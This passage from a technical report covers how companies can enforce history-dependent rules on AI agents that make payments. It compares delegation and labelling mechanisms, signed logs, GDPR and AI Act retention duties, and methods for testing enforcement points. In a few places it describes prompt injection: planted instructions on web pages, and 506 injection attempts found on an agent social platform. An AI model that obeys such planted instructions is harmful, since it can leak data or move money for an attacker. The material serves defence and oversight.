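2. That server checks the token, removes internal details, replaces Ana's internal identity with one that Acme recognises, and signs a grant for Acme's authorisation server. The grant works once and should last at most five minutes, preferably one.
3. Acme's server checks that the grant comes from a company it has an agreement with, and issues an access token for the billing service.

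The grant keeps the transaction identifier so the two companies can match their logs later. It must leave out the internal call chain and anything else that would let Acme reconstruct the company's internal activity. By design, Acme learns who is asking and why, but not what happened before. Trust is also strictly pairwise, so if Acme repeats the procedure with the freight firm, the freight firm has only Acme's account of the company.

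This draft would have helped the purchasing agent. It advises Acme's server against issuing a refresh token, which would let the agent renew its access without going back to the company. Each new grant lets the company apply a lowered limit, but if an access token lasts for days, the agent could keep using the old limit until it expires.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), now at version 1.0, is a standard for communication between agents. It organises work into tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each task has an identifier, a context identifier, a state, a history and outputs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a context as an optional identifier that groups related tasks and messages.

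The company should group events by its own key, not by context, and store Acme's context identifier as an ordinary attribute. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that each broker, an agent that passes work to others, generates its own context and task identifiers for the requests it receives. If Acme and the freight firm work this way, Acme creates one context for step 2 and the freight firm creates another for step 3. If the company grouped events by context, Acme could reset the company's history by starting a new one. Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent list the tasks in a context, but only those it has permission to see, so the company can recover a lost task with Acme but can't look up Acme's task with the freight firm.

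The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions without adding a replacement that records history. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that client software should name itself in each request, but this name is self-reported. Requests can also carry trace identifiers, which let engineers follow a call through every server it reaches. These identifiers help join the logs that each party chose to keep, but they don't prove that the logs are complete or accurate.

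Confirmations have a similar weakness. A server can ask for the user's agreement during a call. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. If Acme's server asks whether the company accepts $3,000 and the client returns "yes", the server can't tell whether Ana or the model gave that answer.

The closest feature to taint labels in the Model Context Protocol (2026) is its tool annotations. These are hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Clients must distrust the hints unless they trust the server, since a tool marked as read-only could still delete files. The hints also describe the tool in general, not the data returned by a particular call.

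A draft from GitHub and OpenAI would add trust and sensitivity labels. According to an unofficial blog on the Model Context Protocol (2026), the labels would apply to individual responses, sensitivity could only rise within a session, and the record of sources would accumulate. But the protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group still lists labels on responses as an open question. For now, two companies can agree on a label and put it in the protocol's metadata field, though off-the-shelf clients will ignore it.

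| Mechanism | Identity | Delegation chain | Action history | Taint | Can it cross to another organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore workload token | Original caller | AgentCore services it passed through | Session identifier only | No | No |
| OAuth actor claim | Subject and current actor | Earlier actors, for information only | No | No | Yes, if the recipient trusts the issuer |
| Transaction token | User or service | Only the service that requested the token | Transaction identifier and fixed details of the request | No | No |
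| Fletcher and colleagues' grant | An identity that the recipient recognises | Removed | Transaction identifier | No | Yes, under a prior agreement |
| A2A 1.0 | Agent's description of itself, which it may sign | No | Task history between two agents | No | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | OAuth access token, and the client's name for itself | No | Trace identifiers | Hints about tools, not data | Yes |

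### DStar: translating labels between partly trusted machines

Two earlier designs suggest how to fill the gaps. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) describes the first, DStar, which extends labels like those of HiStar and Flume to networks where no machine has everyone's full trust.

On each machine, a program called the exporter sends and receives the labelled messages. A "payroll" tag on one machine means nothing on another, so the exporter translates local tags into global ones. Each global tag's name includes its creator's public key, which anyone can use to check the creator's signatures. The exporter sends data with a secrecy tag only if it has signed certificates showing that the receiving machine may handle that tag.

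Suppose the company's external auditor needs payroll data. The company could sign a certificate that entrusts the auditor's gateway with data tagged "payroll", and that gateway would translate the tag into its own label for client secrets. Acme has no such certificate, so the company's gateway would refuse to send it payroll data. An attacker who took over the auditor's gateway could expose only data whose tags the company had entrusted to it. The company could also be selective about incoming labels, accepting Acme's "verified" label on Acme's prices but not on changes to bank details.

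DStar relies on each machine to enforce the labels it receives. A certificate records the company's decision to trust the auditor, but can't make the auditor's agents respect the tag. The company needs some other reason to believe they will, such as a contract or an inspection.

### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed an access token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key *k* and computes a code

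*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

where HMAC is a function that nobody can compute without its key. Each new caveat *c*ᵢ replaces the code with

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The holder has the latest code, so they can add a caveat without contacting the service. To remove one, they would need the code from before it was added, which they can't work out from the current one. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check every caveat.

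For example, a bank could issue the company a macaroon for payments from its account. The company's enforcement point adds "only to Acme" and "at most $3,000", then gives it to Acme's agent to collect the payment. Acme can add "before 17:00 today" and pass it to a collection service, but neither can raise the amount. The bank must still record when the macaroon is used, because the caveats alone don't stop Acme from collecting twice.

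Caveats accumulate like taint labels, but only if someone adds them, so a macaroon without caveats isn't evidence of a clean history. A holder who kept an earlier copy can also use it to avoid the later caveats. The enforcement point should therefore keep the unrestricted macaroon and never give it to the agent.

### A signed history may still be incomplete

Suppose Acme sends a signed log of what its agent did to produce the invoice. The signature lets the company check that nobody has altered the log since Acme signed it. But if Acme's agent read a web page with planted instructions and the log omits it, the signature is still valid. This can happen without any dishonesty by Acme, for example if its agent used a tool that doesn't write to the log.

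Acme could link the entries by including in each one a hash of the entry before. This exposes some omissions but not others:

- If Acme removes an entry from the middle, the next entry's hash no longer matches.
- If Acme cuts off the latest entries, the shorter log still passes the check.
- If Acme never recorded an event, there is no gap to find.
- If Acme keeps two logs and shows them to different customers, the customers find out only by comparing them.

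A signed log can also contain events that never happened. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, but note that signing only commits the organisation to the records' accuracy.

How much an omission matters depends on the rule, as it does when a session restarts. One genuine record from a reliable source may satisfy an approval rule, but checking a prohibition or a cumulative limit requires the complete history. So the company can accept a delivery receipt as evidence that a condition for payment is met, but it can't rely on Acme's log to show that Acme's agent read nothing untrusted. One record isn't enough for an approval that somebody can withdraw. If Acme's sales manager approves a discount and withdraws the approval an hour later, the signed record is still genuine, so the company should check with Acme just before relying on the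 discount.

### Four ways to deal with the missing history

| Response | What the company gains | What remains unknown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat foreign data as untrusted | Protection that doesn't need Acme's cooperation | Whether the data is true, and what Acme does with data it receives | More blocked actions and more reviews |
| Require signed receipts from third parties | Evidence of a particular event | Whether other events happened | The third party has to take part and be reliable |
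| Use a shared intermediary | A record of everything that passed through it | Anything that went another way | The intermediary sees both sides' business, and its failure stops both |
| Rely on contract and audit | Possible compensation, and a reason for Acme to keep honest logs | Often everything until after the payment | Disputes are slow and expensive |

Organisations should treat data from other organisations as untrusted by default. Reid and colleagues recommend this even between organisations with a shared agreement. Every request needs authentication and authorisation, and the receiver should treat a web address from the other side as content, not as an instruction to connect. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours. Moltbook also let people edit posts without logging in, so a post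 could change after a reader had checked it. A company that reviews outside content should therefore save the version it reviewed and act only on that version.

Under this default, the payments agent can still accept Acme's invoice number and amount as typed fields and match them to a purchase order, as it would with a tainted subagent's reply. The $3,000 payment can then go ahead while the enforcement point blocks a new account number in the same message.

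Receipts are most useful for facts that permit a payment. Macaroons support this directly, because a caveat can require a statement from a third party. The company could add the caveat "valid only if the freight firm confirms delivery for invoice 20", and Acme would have to present that confirmation with the macaroon. The receipt must name the invoice so that Acme can't reuse it for another. If Acme pays the freight firm, the firm isn't fully independent either, so a large payment may justify checking with the company's own warehouse.

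Of the four, only an intermediary can provide direct evidence that something didn't happen, and only on its own channel. A marketplace that carries every message between the two agents can confirm that Acme didn't send a second version of the invoice through the marketplace, but it can't rule out that Acme emailed one. For shared environments like this, Reid and colleagues recommend a tamper-evident log, an identity system that links each agent to a verifiable principal, and origin tags that follow data from agent to agent. They also point out that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

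Contracts are necessary because the company can't reverse a payment or recover leaked data on its own. Reid and colleagues recommend terms that require incident reports and set out how disputes will be handled. The contract should also define words such as "authorised" and "delivery", which the two companies' agents may interpret differently. Before a deal becomes final, both agents should state its terms in a fixed format, and a cooling-off period should give people time to object. In the example, these steps could reveal that Acme's agent meant $3,000 before tax. The framework draws these controls from existing research and practice and doesn't measure how much loss each one prevents.

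For routine invoices from a known supplier, the default and a contract are probably enough. The company could add third-party receipts for invoices above a set amount. An intermediary makes most sense where the two sides already trade through one.

### What a shared history gives away

Sharing more history would make some of these checks easier, but it could also disclose confidential information. Suppose the company sent Acme the full log behind its request. Acme might learn that the payments agent had read a rival's quote, that payments above $1,000 need approval and that Ana can still spend $7,000 today. It could then split an invoice into parts of $900 to avoid approval, or use what it learned to raise its next price. The log might also name staff and customers, which brings data protection duties.

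A label reveals much less than the history itself. If the company marks a document "confidential", Acme knows how to handle it without learning where it came from. Labels for outsiders should be coarse, because a label such as "payroll" or "planned takeover" would itself disclose information.

Sometimes a yes-or-no statement is enough. Reid and colleagues suggest verifiable claims, often based on cryptography, that confirm "sufficient funds" without revealing the balance. Similarly, Acme needs to know only that an entitled person has approved invoice 20, not who did so or what else they approved. Such a claim is only as reliable as the records behind it. As with a subagent's replies, repeated answers can together reveal more than intended, and 14 of them could reveal Ana's remaining limit to the dollar. The company should answer once for each real invoice and refuse hypothetical questions.

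The agent can also disclose things by accident. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate working context for each counterparty, which would keep the rival's quote out of the conversation with Acme. They also suggest that the agent work with placeholders, such as a customer number in place of a name, so that it never has the real values and can't leak them. Separate software would then fill in only the values that the recipient may see.

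Two suppliers who receive the same transaction identifier could work out that they are serving the same deal, and Fletcher and colleagues advise operators to weigh this against the benefit for audits. For most suppliers, the identifier is still a better choice than the log. Each company keeps its own log, and if two companies disagree about invoice 20, an auditor both accept can compare their entries under that identifier without showing either the other's records.

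## Keeping action histories within data protection law

An action log also records information about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including what that person does at work. The GDPR doesn't forbid rules that depend on past actions, but a company that extends a history window to more people or a longer period needs a reason it could give to a regulator.

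### Whose data the log contains

The line "09:10, Ana, session A, read payroll file" in the payments agent's log is personal data about Ana, because it shows when she was working and what her agent opened. If the log also stores the tool's result, it contains the salaries of everyone on the payroll. A supplier's email adds the name of somebody who has never used the agent. The GDPR protects a supplier who is a sole trader, but not a company as such.

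*Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes logs as a safeguard that lets a company trace what an agent did, but warns that they can also turn into excessive surveillance of the agent's users. A component used for several kinds of work, such as the language model, is a particular concern because its log collects prompts from all of them. AEPD adds that people may be entitled to ask for a copy of the prompts they wrote.

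### What the GDPR requires of a window

The company first needs a lawful basis for keeping the history. Consent is a poor choice, because staff can rarely refuse their employer freely, and Ana could withdraw hers whenever a limit blocked her. The more likely basis is legitimate interests, which the AEPD accepts for security measures that are necessary and proportionate. The company has to identify its interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the rights of the people recorded don't outweigh that interest.

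The company has a real interest in limiting losses, but to add a 90-day spending cap to the daily one, it must explain what the 90-day total would catch that shorter caps miss. A wider key doesn't always require more personal data, though. For example, the company's $50,000 cap on all staff combined needs only one total and no names.

Purpose limitation means that the company must state why it collects the history and not use it for purposes incompatible with that reason. A manager who used the spending log to compare how hard Ana and Ben work would probably break this rule. The company can't get around the rule by stating a vague purpose such as "business operations". In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns organisations against setting purposes so broad that they cover every possible use.

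Data minimisation limits the history to what its purpose requires. The ICO advises against giving agents access to information just because it might be useful later, and the same objection applies to storing every prompt in case a future rule needs it. However, keeping less history makes it harder to migrate the enforcement state when the company adds a rule.

The history must also be accurate and secure. If someone marked a harmless file "confidential" by mistake, Ana can ask the company to correct the resulting "exposed" state. The enforcement point should log the correction as a new event and recalculate her state.

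### How long regulators expect logs to last

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of months, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommends keeping logs of user activity for six months to a year in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021). In CNIL's view, this is usually long enough to detect and investigate a breach, while a larger store would be more exposed to attack and misuse. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that CNIL repeated this range in its recommendation on web filtering.

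A company can keep logs for longer as an internal control, typically for up to three years. CNIL expects the company to show that misuse would seriously harm the people whose data the system holds, for example because the data is sensitive. It also expects the company to have written procedures for regularly examining the logs. The time limit for prosecuting misuse isn't a sufficient reason by itself. Longer periods are also possible where a law requires them, or for a specific need such as proving facts in a dispute.

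The recommendation isn't binding, and it covers application logs, not those of separate security equipment. An enforcement point has features of both, so CNIL's range is only a guide. The range also applies to the log, not to the enforcement state. The company may keep an audit entry for a year, but that doesn't justify keeping Ana's running total that long when the spending rule needs only 24 hours of it.

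### When blocking an action is an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the people affected can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

Most of the enforcement point's refusals, such as making Ana wait until tomorrow to pay an invoice, fall well short of this. The AEPD lists signs of a significant effect, such as a lasting impact on someone or their exclusion. Blocking someone's wages could qualify, as could an "exposed" state that never ends and prevents Ana from doing her job. The company should therefore have someone who can see why a block was made and has the authority to lift it. A reviewer who always confirms the software's decision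 wouldn't be enough.

### Duties to keep records

Some laws set a minimum retention period instead. The EU's AI Act sets one for high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer is one that uses it.

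The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. It doesn't require anyone to keep every log for that long. Other articles set the retention periods, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces those articles in their current form.

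| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, not logs | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | The same |
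| Second Payment Services Directive, Article 21 | Payment institutions | Records relevant to their authorisation and supervision | At least five years |
| EU anti-money-laundering rules | Banks, payment institutions and other covered businesses | Customer checks and transaction records | Generally five years after the relationship or one-off transaction ends |
| National accounting law, for example the French Commercial Code | Businesses that must keep accounts | Accounts and supporting documents, such as invoices | Ten years in France |

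Of the duties in this table, only those under the AI Act depend on whether a system is high-risk. An agent that pays supplier invoices isn't on the Annex III list, so the six-month minimum doesn't normally apply to it. But the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the company gave the log to a model that scores its staff, that model could be high-risk, and the company would then have to tell the workers before using it.

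The payment rules don't bind a company just because it pays its own suppliers. Its accounting duties cover invoices and payments, but not Ana's prompts or the agent's reading history. If a bank ran a high-risk agent, Articles 19 and 26 would require it to keep the logs as part of its records under financial services law.

None of the AI Act's duties in the table applies yet. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Agents often get new models and tools, so their exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public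 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The six-month minimum also does not apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The two sets of rules rarely conflict, because CNIL's recommended range begins at six months. A company that deletes its logs after six to twelve months will usually satisfy both, as long as it has a reason for including each field.

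The UK's version of the GDPR has the same principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, and it sets no fixed retention period for logs. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information. The EU's AI Act can apply to a British company if people in the EU use its system's output, even though the Act isn't UK law.

### Separating the audit log from the enforcement state

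The company can meet both kinds of duty by keeping the audit log separate from the enforcement state. The audit log is used to explain past decisions and investigate incidents.

CNIL recommends that the audit log record who acted, when, the type of operation and a reference to the data, but not the data itself. The entry for the payroll file would therefore contain a file number but no salaries. CNIL also recommends keeping the log apart from the main system, in a store where applications can add entries but not overwrite them. Only people who strictly need access should have it. For the payments agent, that might be two security staff, but not Ana's manager. The system would also log the security staff's own access.

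The model provider, the gateway and the tool server can each log the same prompt, so deleting it from one log leaves copies in the others. The AEPD suggests that shared components record only the origin and type of each request. The details then stay in a separate log for each kind of work, where the company can control them.

The enforcement state can be even smaller, with labels and counters in place of content and a pseudonym in place of Ana's name. An ordinary hash of her name would be a poor pseudonym, because anyone could hash the names of all forty staff and compare the results. A keyed function such as HMAC prevents this as long as the company stores the key elsewhere.

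The key can change every day so that nobody can use Ana's pseudonym to link her totals over several weeks. A 24-hour window then spans two pseudonyms, today's and yesterday's. The enforcement point can calculate both when Ana makes a request and destroy each key once no active window needs it.

### What pseudonymous counters still reveal

For the company, pseudonymised data is still personal data, because the company can link it back to a person. Other people may manage this without the key. Suppose a pseudonym stays the same all year and the following pattern appears under it:

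- an "exposed" state on the last working day of each month
- no payments from 3 to 14 August
- $6,250 in payments between 10:00 and 11:00 one morning and $3,150 that afternoon

A colleague who knows who handles payroll and who was on holiday in August could identify Ana. Two payments of those amounts under her name in the accounts would confirm it. Changing the pseudonym daily hides the monthly pattern and the holiday, but not the match with the accounts.

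The company could also round each hourly total up to the next $100. This hides the exact amounts and never lets Ana exceed her limit, but it can waste up to $100 of her allowance for each hour in which she makes payments. Rounding gives little privacy if hardly anyone else is paying suppliers at that time, so the company should also restrict access to the counters.

### A retention schedule for the three rules

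The table applies these measures to the payments agent. The periods are one workable choice within CNIL's range. No law prescribes them.

| Rule | Enforcement state | When to delete it | Audit log entry | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule | User's pseudonym, "exposed", and a number for the exposure | When the agent can no longer use the data; a person checks every three months | Time, pseudonym, file reference and verdict | Within 12 months |
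| Spending rule | Hourly totals per user, and open reservations | Totals after 25 hours; reservations when the bank's answer settles them | Payment identifier, time, pseudonym, amount and verdict | Within 12 months |
| Approval rule: unused approvals | Approver, invoice, supplier and amount | After an hour, or earlier if somebody uses or withdraws the approval | Approval or withdrawal, with the approver's pseudonym | Within 12 months |
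| Approval rule: paid invoices | Supplier and invoice number, with no member of staff | With the accounting record | No separate entry | Not applicable |

The hourly totals last 25 hours so that they always cover the full 24-hour window. The list of paid invoices has the longest window and contains the least information about staff, since preventing a second payment doesn't require knowing who made the first.

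Fields within one log entry can have different retention periods. If the enforcement point blocks an email, a reviewer may need its exact text for a few weeks, so the company could store the text separately for 30 days. It can keep the file that links the audit log's pseudonyms to names for as long as it keeps the log. It can keep monthly counts for the whole company indefinitely if nobody can identify a person from them.

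If the main system keeps data for less than six months, CNIL recommends leaving that data out of the log, or using pseudonyms or identifiers that are very hard to trace back to a person. If that is impossible, the company can purge the expired data from the log automatically.

### When a user asks for erasure

Suppose Ana's agent has read the payroll file and paid out $9,000 for her by 16:00, and she then asks the company to erase all her data. If the enforcement point deleted her history at once, her state would return to "clean" and her total to zero. The agent could then email a supplier while the salaries were still in its context, and pay out another $10,000. An attacker who controlled her account could use erasure requests to reset every limit.

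The GDPR's right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data for its purpose or when the person withdraws the consent that the company relied on. It also has exceptions, including for data that the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. While a justified restriction is active, the company still needs the few facts required to enforce it.

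Ana can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. Protecting colleagues' salaries is a strong ground, but keeping her spending totals from last year isn't. Because the outcome depends on the company's reason for each window, it should write those reasons down before anyone asks. If the window is longer than its purpose requires, the company can't rely on that purpose to refuse erasure.

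The company could handle her request as follows:

1. Erase everything that no active rule, legal duty or pending claim requires, such as old prompts and notes.
2. Keep the remaining enforcement state until its deletion date, and stop using it for anything else.
3. Clear the agent's context and delete any notes or files it derived from the payroll data. Then end the "exposed" state.
4. Tell Ana what it has kept and why, when it will delete it, and how she can complain to the regulator.

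The order in step 3 matters, because removing the label first would leave a gap in which the agent could leak the data. Most of the other problems disappear with time, because the company normally has a month to reply, and the 24-hour total and any unused approval will have expired by then.

Ana may instead ask the company to restrict its use of her data while it checks her objection. The GDPR then mostly limits the company to storing the data, which could be read as a ban on consulting her "exposed" state. However, it allows use that protects another person's rights, which should cover blocking an email that might disclose colleagues' salaries. The argument is weaker for a spending cap that protects only the company's money, so the safest course there is to have a person approve her payments until the company has decided.

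Someone else may ask for the erasure. If a former employee has a right to have their salary removed from the payroll file, deleting it from that file doesn't remove it from the agent's notes. The notes must also be deleted, or at least corrected, and Ana's agent must stay "exposed" until then. The label can remain because it doesn't name the former employee.

### Deleting entries from a tamper-evident log

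An append-only log is hard to reconcile with deletion. If hashes link the entries, removing Ana's entries breaks the chain, and an auditor can't tell whether the company was obeying the law or hiding a payment. CNIL recommends timestamping and signing logs as soon as the system creates them, and also purging expired data while preserving the log's integrity, but it leaves the method to the company.

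One method is to keep personal details outside the chain. The system stores the details *m* in a separate database with a long random value *r*, and puts only this code in the chain:

*c* = hash(*r*, *m*)

When the period ends, the company deletes *m* and *r*. The chain still verifies, but nobody can recover the details from *c*. Without the random value, someone could recover them by guessing. With forty staff and a million possible amounts up to $10,000, an entry containing only a name and an amount has 40 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in under a minute and find the match. The fingerprints that MemLineage keeps of deleted memories need the same protection if the memories are short.

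Another method is to encrypt the details and destroy the key when the period ends. This also makes copies in backups unreadable, as long as the backups don't include the key. But the encrypted text still exists, and a weakness found later in the encryption could expose it. Deleting the details is safer where the company can.

For routine expiry, the company can divide the log into monthly segments. It signs the last hash of each segment and places the signed hash at the start of the next, so deleting an old segment doesn't break the later ones. If the company deletes each segment when its oldest entry reaches twelve months, every entry is kept for eleven to twelve months. Before deleting a segment, the company needs to save a snapshot of any enforcement state that still depends on it, such as an exposure that nobody has cleared.

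Segments don't work for a single early erasure request, so the company also needs the random values. The company should log each deletion with the reason and the entries affected, and require two people to approve it. Otherwise, someone who had misused the agent could erase the evidence and claim data protection as the reason. If Acme disputes invoice 20, the company can keep the entries about that invoice until the dispute ends and let the rest expire on schedule.

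## Testing a history window before relying on it

The payments agent's rules depend on many choices about keys, time limits, labels, storage and deletion. A mistake in one of them may go unnoticed until money or data has left the company. Testers can find such mistakes earlier, but only if someone has first written down the expected verdict for each case.

### A one-page specification

The table lists the choices for the company's three rules and two later additions, the cap on all staff combined and the rule on bank details. "Carriers" are the channels that must pass history along with the work.

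| Rule | Grouping key | Duration | Carriers | Storage | If the state is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: no external message after a confidential read | The user, across all sessions and agent copies; also the label on the data | Until the agent can no longer use the data | Subagents, notes, summaries and files all take the label | A central label store, which each gateway writes to before it releases a file | Block external messages and confidential reads |
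| Spending: $10,000 per user | The person who gives the instruction and the person they act for | 24 hours | Every session, subagent, fork and gateway draws on one total | One server for each user's total | Block payments |
| Company total: $50,000 | All staff | 24 hours | The same | One server, with $5,000 leased to a gateway for urgent payments | Block payments, except urgent ones within the lease |
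| Approval above $1,000 | Approvals: the task and the exact invoice. Withdrawals and payments: the invoice, across the company | Approvals and withdrawals: one hour. Payments: as long as the accounting record | None for approvals, so a note or a subagent never brings one along | One server for each invoice | Block payments above $1,000 |
| Bank details: no change under untrusted influence | Every event that influenced the change | Until a person has checked the data | Subagents, their replies, notes and files all take the label | Labels that the enforcement point sets on agents, notes and files | Assume "untrusted" and block the change |

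The same page should settle points on which two testers might disagree:

- "External message" includes file uploads, calendar invitations and the free-text reference on a bank transfer.
- A confidential read counts from the moment the enforcement point authorises it, and a payment from the moment it reserves the amount. Denied payments don't count.
- A named reviewer may release a blocked email, and a finance manager may release named invoices above the company's total. Nobody may release their own request.

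### Moving the same steps to different places

An invariance test takes a history with a known verdict, moves its steps elsewhere and checks that the verdict still matches the specification. The table applies this test to one history that must end in a block and two that are legitimate work.

| Where the second step happens | Ana's agent reads the payroll file, then emails a supplier | It pays $6,000 for her, then $4,000 | She approves invoice 20, then it pays the invoice |
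|---|---|---|---|
| The same session | Block | Allow | Allow |
| A new session for another task | Block | Allow | Ask again |
| A subagent | Block | Allow | Ask again |
| Ben's session, after it retrieves a note from the first step | Block | Allow | Ask again |
| The same session, after the enforcement point restarts | Block | Allow | Allow |
| The same session, through a second gateway | Block | Allow | Allow |

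A script should send these calls straight to the enforcement point, because a model might decline to make them. The enforcement point should have a fake bank and mailbox behind it. The script should also record which rule caused each block. For example, the payments in the middle column need their own approvals, or the approval rule will block them and hide a fault in the spending rule.

The note has to reach Ben's session for a similar reason. If Ana's session retrieved it, the user key would block the email even if the note had lost its label.

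The payments in the middle column use up Ana's limit exactly, so any double counting causes a refusal. In a second run, with $4,001 instead of $4,000, the payment must be blocked except in Ben's session, because he has his own limit. If both runs give the right verdict, the stored total after the first payment was exactly $6,000. The two runs are a good check on restarts, especially if the tester stops the enforcement point after the fake bank has paid but before the payment is logged.

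In the last row, the email should follow the read by a second or less, so that the test catches labels that arrive late. AWS says a second AgentCore gateway evaluates its own rules under the same session identifier. The test should confirm that those rules also count what the first gateway recorded.

Some faults appear only when moves are combined, such as when a subagent starts just after a restart. Each of the five moves can be present or absent, so each history has 32 versions, few enough to run after every change to the rules. The legitimate set should also include an email sent before the payroll read, an email from Ben while Ana is "exposed", and a payment made just after an old one has left the 24-hour window.

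### The link to metamorphic testing

These tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. As Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable*, a tester often doesn't know the correct output for an input, but does know how a particular change to the input should affect the output. For instance, negating a number shouldn't change its square. The tester runs the program on a source input and on a changed, follow-up input, and reports a failure if the two outputs don't have the expected relation.

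Three relations suit a history window:

- Splitting a history never turns a block into an allow. It may turn an allow into "ask again", but only under the approval rule.
- Adding an unrelated event, such as reading a public web page before an email, changes nothing under the confidentiality rule.
- Swapping two harmless reads changes nothing. Swapping the payroll read and the email does change the verdict, because the rule depends on their order.

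The company can apply these relations to thousands of real histories without anyone labelling them. Tests of this kind are harder to apply to natural language. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 of them on three older language models, and a manual check of 937 reported failures found that only about 62% were real, partly because a paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning. An enforcement point returns "allow" or "block", so its outputs are easy to compare. Any remaining false alarms would come from follow-up histories that the specification treats differently from the originals.

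The method misses errors that affect both runs equally. If the enforcement point doesn't count calendar invitations as external messages, it will allow the leak in every version, and the relation will hold. The company therefore also needs some histories whose verdicts a person has worked out from the specification.

### Replaying 10,000 sessions under a wider key

Replay estimates how a different key would affect ordinary work. A program reads old events in order, rebuilds the enforcement state under the proposed key and recomputes each verdict.

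Suppose the company started with a session key for the confidentiality rule and is considering wider keys. The numbers in this example are fictional. The log covers 10,000 sessions over 20 working days, and 4,000 of them include an external message. Reviewers read the messages that each wider key would newly block. They count a session as a real leak if any of those messages contained confidential data, and as a false alarm otherwise.

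| Key | Sessions with a block | New compared with the session key | Real leaks among the new | False alarms among the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 60 | | | |
| User | 300 | 240 | 12 | 228 |
| Whole deployment | 3,100 | 3,040 | 13 | 3,027 |

The user key catches 12 leaks that the session key missed, but it raises false alarms in 5.7% of the sessions with external messages. This adds 12 sessions to review each working day, or about an hour's work at five minutes each. The deployment key is a poor choice because it catches only one more leak and adds 2,799 false alarms.

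Reviewers may not have time to read messages from 3,040 sessions. If they read a random 100 and found no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (roughly 90 sessions) at 95% confidence. They should also sample messages that every key allows, because comparing keys can't reveal a leak that they all allow. For the approval rule, they should instead look for payments that a wider key newly allows.

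Counting false alarms per call can make a rule look better than it is. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *n* calls as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, if each call independently has a chance *p* of raising one. With a 1% chance per call and 15 calls per run (roughly the average run length in its test data), 14% of compliant runs would get at least one false alarm. False alarms under the confidentiality rule aren't independent, because one read affects every later message, so it is better to count affected sessions directly.

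### Where a replay stops being reliable

After the first new block in a session, the old log no longer describes what would have happened. The agent would have received a refusal, and might have reworded the email, asked Ana or tried another tool. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, divide replayed runs into three groups:

- The old and new rules agree at every step, so the log gives the outcome.
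- The new rule ends the run, so the outcome depends on what had already happened and on how the company values a stopped task.
- The agent continues after a refusal, so the company needs similar logged cases, new runs or a range of possible outcomes.

The payments agent falls into the third group because its enforcement point refuses a call and lets the agent continue. Zhao and colleagues tested two gates of this kind on an agent that runs commands in a sandbox. To pass, a gate had to keep harmful runs at or below 25% and task success at or above 37%. From a log of 7,200 runs, they could only narrow the rate of harmful runs to between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second, so they could not tell whether either gate passed.

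They then reran only the blocked runs, starting from states saved just before the block. The reruns gave estimates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live runs, and led to the same decisions to reject the first gate and accept the second. They took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have put the first gate's estimate at 24.45% and led them to accept it wrongly.

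The company could do the same by saving the agent's context and the enforcement state before high-risk calls, and rerunning blocked sessions against the fake bank. Its log also needs the time of each step. Without a record of when harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm ceiling no lower than 15.9% for a gate that stops runs, compared with 6.4% when they had one, because the harm might have come before or after the stop.

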